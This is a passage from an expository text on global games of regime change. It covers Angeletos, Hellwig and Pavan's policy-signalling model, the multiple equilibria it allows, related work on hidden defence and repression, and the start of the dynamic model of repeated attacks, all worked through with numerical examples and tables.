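The policymaker can prevent the attack by raising the cost of attacking to r*, which costs her C(r*) = 0.2. If she doesn't, she loses θ, the value of the regime, if the regime falls, or an amount equal to the size of the attack if it survives. She therefore raises the cost of attacking when C(r*) is no larger than either θ or the size of the attack she would otherwise face. The table shows this choice for four regimes, using the cutoff x* = 0.284 derived below.

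| Strength θ | Attack if r stays at 0.5 | Payoff from staying at 0.5 | Payoff from raising to 0.6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 91% | 0 (falls) | −0.05 | stay |
| 0.25 | 63% | 0 (falls) | 0.05 | raise |
| 0.35 | 26% | 0.09 | 0.15 | raise |
| 0.45 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.25 | stay |

The regimes that intervene thus form an interval from θ* to θ**. The policy maker is indifferent at both ends. At the lower end, the cost of intervening equals the value of the regime:

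θ* = C(r*).

At the upper end, it equals the size of the attack that the regime would otherwise withstand:

Φ((x* − θ**)/σ) = C(r*).

The citizen at the cutoff must be indifferent too. If she sees r₀, she knows that regimes between θ* and θ** would have raised the cost. The regime must therefore be either below θ*, in which case it falls, or above θ**, in which case it survives. She is indifferent if

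Pr(θ < θ* | x*) / [Pr(θ < θ* | x*) + Pr(θ > θ** | x*)] = r₀.

The second probability in the bracket is Φ((x* − θ**)/σ), which equals θ* by the two conditions on the policy maker. The first must then be r₀θ*/(1 − r₀). It is also 1 − Φ((x* − θ*)/σ), which gives x* in terms of θ*. Combining these results yields

θ** = θ* + σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − r₀θ*/(1 − r₀)) − Φ⁻¹(θ*)] and x* = θ** + σΦ⁻¹(θ*).

With r* = 0.6, θ* is 0.20, θ** is about 0.37 and x* is about 0.284. Based on her private signal alone, a citizen whose signal is x* sees a 20 percent chance that the regime's strength is below 0.20, a 60 percent chance that it is in the range where the regime would intervene, and a 20 percent chance that it is higher. When she sees that r is still 0.5, she rules out the middle range. She now sees a 50 percent chance that the regime will fall, so at a cost of 0.5 she is indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

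The same construction works for any r* above r₀, as long as θ** is at least θ*, which requires C(r*) to be at most 1 − r₀. In the example, r* can be anything up to 0.75. There is therefore a continuum of active-policy equilibria, and the table lists a few.

| r* | Regime falls below | Regimes that intervene, σ = 0.1 | Regimes that intervene, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.50 | none | none |
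| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.36 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.400 to 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | only 0.50 | only 0.50 |

In the active-policy equilibria, a larger intervention goes with a higher threshold below which regimes fall, whereas in the basic game a higher cost of attacking lowers that threshold. If r were fixed, the threshold would be 0.4 at r = 0.6 and 0.3 at r = 0.7. In the active-policy equilibria, it is 0.2 at r* = 0.6 and 0.4 at r* = 0.7. Nobody attacks a regime that has raised the cost to r*, so the threshold depends only on which regimes are strong enough to do so.

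Citizens' expectations about intervention also affect regimes that never intervene. Take a regime of strength 0.45, which leaves the cost of attacking at 0.5 in both of the following cases. If citizens expect no regime to intervene, about 69 percent of them attack and the regime falls. If they expect regimes in trouble to raise the cost to 0.6, only 5 percent attack and it survives. A citizen with a signal of 0.4 sees the same policy in both cases, but she puts the chance that the regime falls at 84 percent in the first and about 4 percent in the second. In the second case, she reasons that a regime near 0.3 would have intervened, and her signal makes a strength below 0.2 unlikely.

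*Coordination and Policy Traps* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2003), an earlier version that deals with currency pegs, calls this predicament a policy trap. People's expectations determine both which policy is best and whether it works. A policy maker with a regime of strength 0.3 does best to spend 0.2 if citizens treat 0.6 as enough. If they require 0.7, saving the regime costs more than it is worth, and she lets it fall. If they ignore policy, she would lose the regime and whatever she spent.

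### Better private information

As σ shrinks, θ* stays fixed and θ** moves down towards it. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* uses uniform errors, which make the width of the interval between them 2σ(1 − θ*/(1 − r₀)), proportional to the noise. Well-informed citizens rarely attack a regime clearly above θ*, so only regimes just above the threshold need to intervene.

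In the limit, a regime almost never intervenes in any of these equilibria. An observer who recorded only policies could not tell the equilibria apart, though regimes with strength below 0.1 fall in one and those with strength below 0.5 fall in another. Any regime with strength between 0 and 0.5 may still fall or survive.

### Signalling and coordination

The model has multiple equilibria only because it combines signalling with coordination. If the policy maker had to set r before learning θ, her choice would reveal nothing about the regime. Citizens would then play the basic game with r as the cost of attacking, which has the single threshold 1 − r.

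If one large opponent replaces the crowd, the policy maker's choice still reveals something, but the opponent doesn't need that information. Suppose an army commander controls enough troops to bring down any regime weaker than 1, and the error in his signal is never larger than σ. If his signal is below 1 − σ, he is certain that his attack will succeed and earn him 1 − r, which is positive at every r the policy maker can choose. He therefore attacks whatever the policy maker does, and as σ vanishes, the regime falls exactly when its strength is below 1. An ordinary citizen with the same signal can't be so sure, because the success of an attack also depends on how others interpret the policy.

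In these equilibria, what citizens learn from the policy depends on what they expect regimes to do. If they expect no intervention, they learn nothing from seeing r = 0.5. If they expect regimes in trouble to choose 0.6, seeing 0.5 lets them rule out values of θ between 0.20 and 0.37, and if they expect 0.7, they can rule out a different interval. The policy never reveals θ itself. When citizens instead see a precise public signal from outside, its precision is part of the description of the game and is the same in every equilibrium. Angeletos and colleagues point out that in models with market prices, the information content of the price does not vary across equilibria either, even though the price depends on people's choices.

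Signalling before a coordination game does not always produce multiple equilibria, however. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022) studies a leader who shares her followers' goal, such as the vanguard of a revolution or the first country to adopt a green policy. The leader knows θ and decides first whether to invest, and the followers see her choice. Each player who invests receives θ plus the share of the other players who invest, minus 1. If everyone knew θ, the game would have several equilibria when θ is positive but small.

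If the followers' private signals are noisy enough, there is only one equilibrium, and in it everyone invests whenever θ is positive. To see why noise helps, suppose that there are two followers and that the leader invests whenever θ is above 0. A follower with a signal of 0 who sees her invest knows that θ is positive. If his signal's error has a standard deviation of 1, he now expects θ to be about 0.8. His payoff falls by at most 0.5 if the other follower stays out, so he invests regardless. If the standard deviation is 0.1, he expects θ to be only about 0.08, and fear of being left alone can keep him out. In *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023), Kyriazis and Lou call this a "knowledge trap" because the followers' better information allows the bad outcome.

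The conflict of interest explains which regimes intervene. In the leader's game, the higher θ is, the more she wants to invest, so her investment is good news for everyone. By contrast, a strong regime has the least need to intervene, so citizens learn from an intervention that the policy maker was worried, but also that the regime is not hopelessly weak.

### Defence that citizens cannot see

In the 2006 model, multiple equilibria depend on signalling, but in other models a regime's defence can produce them without it. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) models a currency attack with a large investor who wants the peg to survive and can offset part of the attack at a cost. She acts at the same time as the small traders, who don't see what she does. Like the policy maker, she acts only when her private signal is in a middle range, since her defence makes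 no difference if the currency is hopeless or safe.

If traders expect the policymaker to defend the peg, they attack less. A smaller attack widens the range of strengths in which her defence decides the outcome, which gives her more reason to defend. For one set of parameters, the 2006 paper proves that there are exactly three equilibria in which traders use a common cutoff, two with defence and one without. In these three, an undefended peg collapses if its strength is below about 0.004, 0.044 and 0.081 respectively.

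This shows that the mechanism can work, but the example is extreme. The traders' cost of attacking is 0.919, so they attack only if they are almost sure the attack will succeed, and the investor can offset an attack by 80 percent of them. Most of the currencies she can rescue have negative strength and would collapse without any attack.

If the defender chooses her strength rather than learning it, secrecy can have the opposite effect. *How Jeremy Bentham would defend against coordinated attacks* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2015) uses Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates cannot see the guards, as a model for governments facing revolution and central banks defending a peg. A warden pays for guards, and a revolt succeeds if more prisoners join it than there are guards. If prisoners observe the number of guards with slight errors, the warden needs guards in proportion to the number of prisoners.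 If there are many prisoners and they cannot observe the number of guards at all, then in the unique equilibrium the warden randomises between the lowest guard levels and almost nobody revolts.

In a large prison, the number of rebels is nearly always close to its average. If that average were near the number of guards, a breakout would be quite likely, and the warden would hire more guards. If it were far below, no prisoner would want to revolt, and the warden would dismiss guards. The only equilibrium therefore has a minimal guard and a tiny chance of revolt. In the published version, *Regime change games with an active defender* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2021), the equilibrium is again unique only if there are sufficiently many potential attackers.

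Hidden defence therefore does not by itself determine the number of equilibria. The warden's only strength is the defence she buys, so prisoners have no underlying strength to guess at, and she values preventing a breakout more than the cost of a full guard. Few governments start with no strength of their own. A government that has inherited an army of uncertain loyalty seems closer to the 2006 model, provided that citizens can see what the government does.

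### Beliefs after unexpected moves

Signalling games tend to have many equilibria, often only because Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after a move that nobody was expected to make. The theorist can then choose beliefs that punish any such move. The equilibrium without intervention may seem to rely on this freedom, since it needs citizens to think worse of the regime after a surprise rise in r.

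The standard test is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. It rules out beliefs that attribute an unexpected move to someone who could not have gained from it, however favourably others responded. In the example, suppose nobody expects intervention and the policy maker raises r to 0.6 anyway. Regimes below 0.20 could not gain, because survival is worth less to them than the 0.2 that the move would cost. Regimes above about 0.58 could not gain either, because the attack they face is already smaller than 0.2. Regimes between 0.20 and 0.58 might gain, and this range includes both sides of 0.5. Citizens with signals below 0.5 can therefore still reasonably believe that the regime is below 0.5, and so they attack.

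The active-policy equilibria pass the criterion in the same way. If citizens expect a policy of 0.6 and see 0.55, any regime between 0.10 and about 0.41 could have chosen it. If citizens keep attacking on signals below x*, regimes up to about 0.33 fall, so citizens have no compelling reason to stop. No regime could gain by setting the policy above 0.6, so the criterion does not restrict beliefs after such a choice.

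Some equilibria depend on a threat that seems implausible. Suppose citizens attack whenever r is below r*, however high their own signals are. Every regime above θ* must then intervene, including regimes that citizens privately believe to be invincible. Such equilibria can exist if private errors can be arbitrarily large, because then no signal rules out a regime that is about to fall. If errors are bounded, citizens with high enough signals know that the regime will survive, and these equilibria disappear. The equilibria described above exist in both cases.

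### Policy seen with noise

Another doubt concerns the assumption that everybody sees r perfectly. Removing common knowledge of θ eliminated the multiple equilibria of the original revolt game, so removing common knowledge of r might do the same here. Angeletos and colleagues test this with two kinds of private noise.

Suppose first that each citizen sees r with a private error of at most 0.01. Citizens expect r to be either 0.5 or 0.6, so someone who sees 0.594 can be certain that r is 0.6 and that everyone else knows this too. Because the gap between the two expected policies is much larger than the errors, citizens reach the same certainty as before.

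The policy maker is now tempted to set r slightly below 0.6 and hope that few people notice. Suppose the errors are uniform and she chooses 0.599, which gains her 0.002. But 5 percent of citizens see a value below 0.59, which is too low to have come from 0.6, and they return to attacking if their signals are below x*. Between 1 and 4 percent of citizens then attack, depending on the regime's strength, and she loses between 0.01 and 0.04. When the errors are small, many citizens notice even a tiny cut in r, so she does better to set r at 0.6. The result therefore requires small errors and an r* that is not too close to r₀.

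The second kind of noise removes certainty altogether. With a small probability, a citizen's report of the policy reflects the lowest cost, whatever the policy maker chose, and otherwise it reflects the true r. Either way, the report also includes a positive error that is usually small but can be of any size. Every combination of reports and private signals can now occur in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule determines beliefs after all of them.

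In the example, a report is misleading with probability 5 percent, and the error has an exponential distribution with mean 0.02. A report above 0.6 is then about 140 times as likely if the true cost is 0.6 as if it is 0.5. A report below 0.6 is 20 times as likely if the true cost is 0.5 as if it is 0.6. The equilibrium equations still have a solution with r* = 0.6. Regimes between about 0.24 and 0.39 intervene, and those below 0.24 fall. Citizens with low reports attack if their private signals are below 0.31, while those with high reports attack only if their signals are below about −0.01. About 4 percent of citizens attack a regime of strength 0.24 even after it has intervened.

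The equilibrium without intervention also survives. If no regime ever raises r, a high report is only noise, so citizens ignore it, and then no regime has a reason to raise r. A private signal about θ is equally informative whatever citizens expect regimes to do, but a private report about r is informative only if citizens expect different regimes to choose different values of r.

Small noise in the policy therefore does not restore a single outcome, although the proof covers only these forms of noise. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, suspect that a rich enough set of small changes to the information, including to how citizens learn about policy, could select one equilibrium. As in the theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz, different changes would probably select different equilibria, so an outside observer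 who did not know which change applied would be no better able to predict the outcome.

### Policies that only burn money

The result does not depend on the main model's quite special payoff for the policy maker. In an extension, Angeletos and colleagues allow the policy to strengthen the regime directly, as when a central bank borrows reserves, and allow the regime's strength to differ from its value to the policy maker. Equilibria with intervention still exist, though the regimes in which the policy maker intervenes may no longer form one interval and may include the weakest regimes that could survive.

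Suppose a dictator cares only about staying in power. He values this equally whatever his regime's strength, and more than the intervention costs. He doesn't mind an attack that fails, so he intervenes only if he would otherwise fall. With r₀ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, regimes between 0 and about 0.18 intervene, and every regime above 0 survives. The dictators who intervene are now the ones closest to collapse, and the intervention still works because citizens expect it to.

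The policy need not make attacking more costly. It can be pure "money burning", such as a lavish military parade, which costs the policy maker something and leaves citizens' payoffs unchanged. In the running example, suppose the cost of attacking stays at 0.5 and the policy maker can spend 0.2 on a parade. If citizens stay home after the parade, the regimes that hold one are the same regimes that would have raised the cost to 0.6, and those below 0.20 fall. This is because the formulas for θ** and x* depend on r₀, but on r* only through its cost to the policy maker. The results therefore do not depend on deterrence in the usual sense, where citizens stay home because attacking has become more dangerous.

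### Central banks, the IMF and dictators

Angeletos and colleagues wrote mainly with financial crises in mind. A central bank can defend a currency by raising interest rates, borrowing reserves abroad or taxing capital outflows, and each of these makes an attack more expensive or less likely to succeed. Each also suggests that the bank expects an attack it could not otherwise withstand. Similarly, investors may take an injection of liquidity into the banking system as a sign of distress. A loan from the International Monetary Fund can ease a debt crisis, but it can also reveal that a country is weak enough to need one. In the model, the size of the loan and the state of the country are not enough to predict whether such help will backfire.

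In these equilibria, the policy maker knows how speculators will respond. A real central bank rarely does, and in the 2003 version Angeletos and colleagues let r* vary at random with a market mood that speculators know and the bank does not. In the running example, suppose that r* is 0.6 with probability three quarters and 0.7 otherwise, and that private errors are very small. Raising the cost to 0.6 then has an expected payoff of 0.75θ − 0.2, which is positive when θ is above about 0.27. A regime just above this strength raises the cost to 0.6 but still falls one time in four, so the same policy from the same regime can succeed or fail.

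"Signaling in a Global Game: Coordination and Policy Traps" connects its model to a study by the economist Aart Kraay of 192 successful and failed speculative attacks, which found that interest rates had no consistent relationship with whether an attack succeeded. This fits a model in which the response to policy depends on speculators' expectations, but it is weak evidence for that model. Central banks tend to raise rates when they are in trouble, and controlling for published figures may miss much of that trouble. Higher rates could therefore deter speculators and still show no association with the outcome of attacks.

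The political reading replaces the interest rate with repression or concessions. Angeletos and Pavan mention a dictator who strengthens his militia, suppresses dissent, gives his supporters a larger stake in the regime or offers democratic reforms. They also mention a party leader who makes promises to keep members and donors from defecting. Reforms and repression can play the same role in the model because both are costly, and a ruler who was either secure or doomed would use neither.

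In the equilibrium that *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* analyses, nobody attacks after an intervention. The paper's example of a heavy police presence, which may suggest that a leader expects to fall and provoke more aggressive attacks, therefore does not illustrate its result. The example reflects a common intuition that a visible crackdown shows fear and so encourages protest. This intuition fits the equilibrium without intervention better, because citizens there would take an unexpected crackdown as bad news about the regime. That would cancel the crackdown's deterrent effect but would not make the attack any larger. Crackdowns that lead to revolution appear only if rulers can misjudge how citizens will respond, as a central bank can misjudge the mood of a market.

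The model assumes that everyone knows which policy level r* the others treat as a sign that the regime will survive, but it does not explain how they come to agree on it. Currency traders might learn this from earlier attacks on similar pegs. Citizens who have never seen their government threatened have little experience to draw on, and they may disagree about what a curfew or a promise of elections means.

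## Predictions that hold in every equilibrium of the policy game

Angeletos and Pavan argue that the equilibria of the policy game have a good deal in common, and that an outside observer can rely on these common features without knowing which equilibrium citizens are playing. This is their answer to the complaint that a theory with multiple equilibria seems to predict nothing. The equilibria still differ in the running example, where a regime of strength 0.3 may fall or survive, and its policy maker may intervene at any of a range of levels or not at all. The 2006 paper could not show what the equilibria have in common, because it guessed the form of some equilibria and checked that they worked, which proves that several exist but not what all of them must look like.

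### A wider family of games

In the family of games that Angeletos and Pavan study, the regime survives if a function R(θ, r, A) is positive. R rises with the regime's strength, falls with the size of the attack, and may rise with the policy r. Attacking lowers an agent's payoff by Q(r), and raises it by Z(θ, r) if the regime falls. The policy maker gets W(θ, r, A) if the regime survives and L(θ, r) if it falls. Intervening always lowers her payoff, a larger attack never raises it, and she gains more from saving a stronger regime. Once the regime has fallen, the size of the attack does not affect her payoff. Angeletos and Pavan defend this last assumption with the example of a deposed dictator, who may well be dead. The 2006 game is the case R = θ − A, Q = r, Z = 1, W = θ − A − C(r) and L = −C(r).

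They add the assumption that very strong regimes never gain from intervening, whatever citizens do. The 2006 payoffs do not meet it, because even an invincible regime would give up 0.2 in payoff to avoid an attack by everybody, which is why the implausible threats described earlier could work. To fit the running example into the family, suppose that failed attacks matter less and less to regimes as their strength approaches 2, so that no regime above 2 would give up 0.2 to stop one. The thresholds computed so far stay the same.

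### What all the equilibria share

In every equilibrium, either no regime intervenes or all those that do choose the same level r*. A policy maker who knows θ can predict the attack, so she never intervenes if she is going to fall, because falling without intervening is better. When citizens see an intervention that occurs in equilibrium, they therefore know the regime will survive, and nobody attacks. Since every such intervention stops the attack completely, each policy maker who intervenes picks the cheapest one, which is r*.

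Any regime with θ above θ* = C(r*) can then survive by choosing r*, so none of these regimes falls. For a regime below θ*, choosing r* would cost more than survival is worth, and an elimination argument starting from the lowest θ shows that these regimes fall. In the example, r* can't exceed 0.75, and no regime above 0.5 falls in any equilibrium.

A similar elimination argument, starting with the strongest regimes, shows that strong regimes do not intervene. Take r* = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, so that θ* = 0.2. Suppose a citizen sees no intervention and has a signal of 1.2. The belief most favourable to attacking is that every regime between 0.2 and 2 would have intervened. The regime must then be either below 0.2, in which case it falls, or above 2, in which case it survives. Her signal is far from both ranges but closer to 2, so she stays home. So does any citizen with a signal above 1.1, the midpoint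 between 0.2 and 2. A regime of strength 1.3 therefore faces an attack of at most about 2 percent if it does nothing, and it will not pay 0.2 to prevent that. The same holds for every regime above 1.18, and once citizens know this, those with signals somewhat below 1.1 stay home too.

| Round | No regime above this strength intervenes | Without intervention, no citizen with a signal above this attacks |
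|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The limit is the pair θ** and x* of the equilibrium constructed earlier. The process would reach this pair from any starting point, so the limit doesn't depend on how strong a regime must be before intervention is pointless, as long as some regimes are that strong.

Three further predictions hold in every equilibrium, and the last two already appeared in the constructed equilibria. Weaker regimes are at least as likely to fall as stronger ones. When r* is higher, more regimes fall and fewer intervene. Intervention becomes very rare as private noise vanishes, but better information among citizens does not change whether a regime survives.

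### The same game under common knowledge

When everyone knows θ, nearly all of these predictions fail. Citizens can hold a separate expectation for each strength, so regimes of strength 0.2 may survive while regimes of strength 0.9 fall. Different regimes may intervene at different levels, and intervention need not be rare. Only the predictions implied by dominance remain: regimes of strength 0 or below fall, regimes of strength above 1 survive, and neither kind intervenes.

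Under common knowledge, a regime of strength 0.4 can choose any policy from 0.5 to 0.70 in some equilibrium. With noise of σ = 0.1, it can choose only from 0.5 to about 0.517 or from about 0.644 to 0.70. With σ = 0.01, its choices are practically limited to 0.5 and the range from about 0.697 to 0.70. As σ goes to zero, only 0.5 and 0.70 remain, and at 0.70 the cost of the intervention equals the value of the regime. Noise narrows the choices because citizens can't tell a regime of strength 0.40 from one of 0.41, so what they expect of one constrains what they can expect of the other.

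### Bounds without a theory of selection

An analyst with beliefs about which equilibrium is likely can turn the model into a probability forecast. Suppose she thinks r* is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 0.75. A regime of strength 0.1 then falls with probability 80 percent, one of 0.3 with probability 40 percent and one of 0.45 with probability 10 percent. An analyst with different beliefs would get different probabilities, but they would also decline with strength. Models with one equilibrium usually predict a definite outcome for each strength, and researchers add an error term before taking them to data. In this model, uncertainty about the equilibrium can replace the error term.

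Even if she has no idea which equilibrium is likely, she can compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any equilibrium allows. Suppose strengths are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5.

| | Probability that the regime falls | Probability that it raises the cost to 0.55 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No option to intervene | 50% | 0% |
| Policy game, σ = 0.1 | 25% to 50% | 0% to 13% |
| Policy game, σ = 0.01 | 25% to 50% | 0% to 1.3% |

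Under common knowledge, the first range would be 25 to 75 percent, so private noise removes its upper half. The option to intervene can only reduce the chance of collapse.

For a single regime, however, the bounds are often useless. For regimes between 0 and 0.5, they run from 0 to 1, and better information among citizens does not narrow them. These are also the regimes people would want to forecast. The bounds on intervention are much tighter, but they imply that intervention hardly ever happens, which is hard to distinguish from what many other theories predict.

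Angeletos and Pavan suggest that analysts could learn from the data which equilibrium is being played. In the model, an analyst who saw a single intervention at 0.6 could infer that the regimes in danger are those with strength below 0.2, provided that citizens of comparable countries play the same equilibrium. This is a strong assumption. Citizens don't know their regime's strength, θ, so their expectations can't depend on it directly, but they may depend on the country's history, which is related to θ. If strong regimes tend to have citizens who are hard to deter, strength and survival may be unrelated across countries even though each country follows the model. Studies that estimate regime change games from data on coups avoid the problem by assuming a single equilibrium. Strength is also hard to observe. A central bank's reserves may become public later, but there is rarely a record of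 how many protesters a dictator's army would have resisted.

The prediction that every intervention works is too strong, since governments sometimes fall after declaring martial law. Angeletos and Pavan show that their results survive if an outside event sometimes topples the regime, as long as this is not too likely. They have not worked out what happens when the size of the attack itself is unpredictable.

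### Who gains from a larger intervention

Without the option to intervene, the game has one equilibrium, so a policy maker might wish to give the option up before learning θ. Weak regimes never gain from giving it up, because they would fall without it, but strong regimes may. Suppose σ = 0.4 and citizens expect regimes in trouble to choose a policy of 0.55. Citizens who see no intervention then attack if their signal is below about 0.61, compared with 0.5 if no regime could intervene. As a result, 7 percent of citizens attack a regime of strength 1.2, instead of 4 percent. Angeletos and Pavan prove that this disadvantage of having the option disappears when private signals are precise enough.

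*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* compares the active-policy equilibria. Private errors are uniform between −σ and σ, and the policy maker has the same payoffs as in the 2006 game. If σ is at most (1 − r₀)/(2r₀), a higher r* hurts every type that it affects. If σ is larger, a higher r* still hurts the types that intervene but helps some stronger types that do not. With r₀ = 0.5, the threshold is σ = 0.5. The table uses the costs from the running example, 0.1 for a policy of 0.55 and 0.2 for a policy of 0.60.

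| σ | Strength | Payoff when r* = 0.55 | Payoff when r* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 (raises) | 0 (falls) |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 (raises) | 0.05 (raises) |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 (no attack) | 0.18 (attack of 15%) |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 (raises) | 0 (falls) |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 (raises) | 1.10 (raises) |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.675 (attack of 7.5%) | 1.725 (attack of 2.5%) |

A higher r* hurts the regimes that intervene, because intervention costs them more. Its effect on the others depends on how citizens interpret inaction. When r* rises from 0.55 to 0.60, for example, regimes with strength between 0.1 and 0.2 stop intervening and fall, which makes inaction a worse sign for the regime in the eyes of the citizen at the old cutoff. Some stronger regimes also stop intervening, because they would rather endure a small attack than bear the intervention cost of 0.2, and this makes inaction a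 better sign.

The noise determines which change is larger. With σ = 0.1, the citizen's beliefs cover a range of 0.2, so the regimes between 0.1 and 0.2 account for 50 percentage points of probability. With σ = 1, they account for 5. The change among strong regimes is 10 points in both cases, because the marginal regime faces an attack as large as the cost of intervening, and that cost has risen by 0.1. At r₀ = 0.5, the citizen weighs the two changes equally, so she becomes more willing to attack when σ = 0.1 and less willing when σ = 1.

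Noise above the dividing line is large. At σ = 0.5, a citizen's error can be half the distance between a regime that collapses without an attack and one that no attack can bring down. The line is lower when attacking is already dangerous (0.125 when r₀ = 0.8), so the result is more relevant to harsh dictatorships than to currency markets.

The paper misleadingly describes the result as a benefit of "aggressive" intervention to strong policy makers. The policy makers who benefit do not intervene, and none of them can bring about the benefit, because citizens' expectations determine r*.

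### Whether repression betrays fear

The paper also interprets its result politically, suggesting that harsh measures can be a "signal of fear" and invite larger attacks. As the previous section noted, no larger attack follows an intervention in the equilibria it analyses, and the argument above rules one out in every equilibrium of the wider family. A larger attack can, however, follow an unexpected intervention. To prove that an equilibrium without intervention exists, Angeletos and Pavan suppose that after any surprise increase in the policy, short of a very large one, every citizen attacks, believing that the regime is weak enough to fall. This is an extreme belief for a citizen whose own signal is high, but the model allows it. Policy makers foresee this response, so a crackdown could bring out larger crowds only through the kind of misjudgement described earlier.

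Some evidence fits this. The security magazine Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II* summarises work by Davenport and colleagues on 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. Repression heavier than people had anticipated could bring out more protesters, who took it as a sign of insecurity. It also helped rulers keep the support of their armies, so a ruler who feared a coup might accept the larger protests. But in the passage Inkstick quotes, the researchers attribute the backlash to "moral outrage", which would make a citizen more willing to attack even if her estimate of the regime's strength hadn't changed. Counts of protests can't distinguish that mechanism from one in which repression changes her estimate.

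Evidence from Russia points the other way. Tertytchnaya, a political scientist, combined detailed data on authorised and unauthorised protests with a survey experiment, and found that protesters were less able to win public support when the authorities had denied them a permit. This is a weak test of the model, because any regime can easily refuse a permit, so a refusal reveals nothing about strength. Support for protesters is also not the same as a belief that they will win. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people see obstruction as a sign of fear. The study that *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling* cites as documentation of the effect is mainly about why the Chinese government tolerates small economic protests.

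Citizens may also learn something other than the regime's strength. In *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025), activists decide whether to organise, and the regime then concedes or represses them, either openly or, at a cost, in secret. The public then decides whether to protest, and a protest succeeds only if the activists have organised. Open repression is dangerous for the regime because the public learns from it that there is a movement to join. But it also affects what people think of the activists' aims, and they stay home if they conclude that the activists' success would harm them. A threatened regime may therefore gain from either showing or hiding its repression.

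Governments can choose to hide repression, which undermines tests based on visible crackdowns. Titova and colleagues show that when repression becomes easier to hide, total repression can rise while visible repression falls. They find a negative correlation between visible and hidden repression in the records of Brazil's truth commission on the military dictatorship. They also use opinion surveys and the equilibrium conditions of their model to estimate visible and total repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Visible repression rose, but estimated total repression was close to its maximum throughout. An observer who compared protests with visible repression alone would conclude that Russians were responding to a growing crackdown, when much of the change may have been in how much repression the government let them see.

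## Repeated attacks: the 2007 dynamic model

In the revolt game and the policy game, citizens can attack only once. A real opposition movement can try again after a failure, and everyone then knows that the regime survived the earlier attempt. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos and colleagues add repeated attacks to the basic revolt game. Public knowledge that the regime survived can bring back multiple equilibria without any signal from a policy maker, even if private information is precise enough to give a single equilibrium in the one-shot game.

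### What a failed attack tells everyone

The regime's strength θ stays fixed. In each period, every citizen either attacks or stays home, with the same payoffs as before, until the regime falls and the game ends. Citizens start with a common belief that θ is normally distributed with mean z and precision α. Each citizen also receives a new private signal every period. She can combine all her signals into one average, xₜ, whose precision βₜ is the sum of the signals' precisions. Nobody sees how many others attacked, so the only public news is that the regime still stands.

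Under these assumptions, a citizen's payoff today doesn't depend on what she did yesterday, and she is too small to affect the outcome. She can therefore treat each period separately and follow the same rule as in the one-shot game. Angeletos and colleagues consider only equilibria in which citizens with higher signals are less likely to attack and citizens don't base their decisions on their own past choices.

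The first period is the one-shot game, so regimes up to some threshold θ*₁ fall. If the regime survives to the second period, it is common knowledge that θ is above θ*₁. Since θ*₁ is above 0, everyone knows that the regime won't collapse without an attack, which removes the starting point of the elimination argument. A citizen who expects everyone else to stay home now stays home too, however low her signals are. "No further attack" is therefore an equilibrium in every period after the first.

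Unlike the public signals discussed earlier, the regime's survival can only make it look stronger, and how much stronger depends on the equilibrium, because surviving a large attack is better evidence of strength than surviving a small one. Attacks are still strategic complements within a period, but they are substitutes across periods, since a more aggressive attack that fails today discourages attacks tomorrow.

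### Finding every threshold equilibrium

Suppose the regime has survived everything that would have brought down regimes up to θ*ₜ₋₁. If citizens attack again, there is a new signal cutoff x*ₜ and a new, higher strength threshold θ*ₜ. The condition on the regime has the same form as in the one-shot game:

θ*ₜ = Φ(√βₜ (x*ₜ − θ*ₜ)).

The indifferent citizen now takes the regime's survival into account:

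Pr(θ ≤ θ*ₜ | x*ₜ, θ > θ*ₜ₋₁) = c.

On the basis of x*ₜ and the initial belief alone, she would think that θ has mean m = (βₜx*ₜ + αz)/(βₜ + α) and precision βₜ + α. Her condition is therefore

1 − Φ(√(βₜ + α) (m − θ*ₜ)) / Φ(√(βₜ + α) (m − θ*ₜ₋₁)) = c.

The denominator is the probability that the regime would have survived so far. Without it, this would be the one-shot condition.

One can now find all the equilibria of this type period by period:

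1. Solve the one-shot game for the first threshold, θ*₁.
2. In the next period, look for solutions of the two conditions with a threshold above the previous one.
3. If there are none, nobody attacks and the threshold stays where it was. If there are some, citizens may play any of them, or nobody may attack.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the resulting threshold.

The choice at each step affects what is possible later, because it determines what the regime's survival will reveal.

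Step 2 usually has either two solutions or none. If the new threshold is barely above the old one, the attack can succeed against only a few of the remaining regimes, so the citizen at the cutoff thinks it will probably fail. If the new threshold is close to 1, nearly everyone must join, including citizens whose signals suggest that the regime is invincible. The cutoff citizen's chance of success is therefore highest somewhere in between. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, stated that this chance always has a single peak. The published version says only that this can be proved when the old threshold is at least one half, and that simulations suggest it also holds below that. The main results don't require a single peak.

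### A second attack in numbers

Let c = 0.5, α = 1 and z = 1, so that citizens initially expect the regime's strength to be 1, the level above which no attack can succeed. In the first period β = 1, and citizens attack if their signals are below about −0.57. Regimes with strength below about 0.22 fall. A regime of strength 0.4 faces an attack by 17 percent of citizens and survives.

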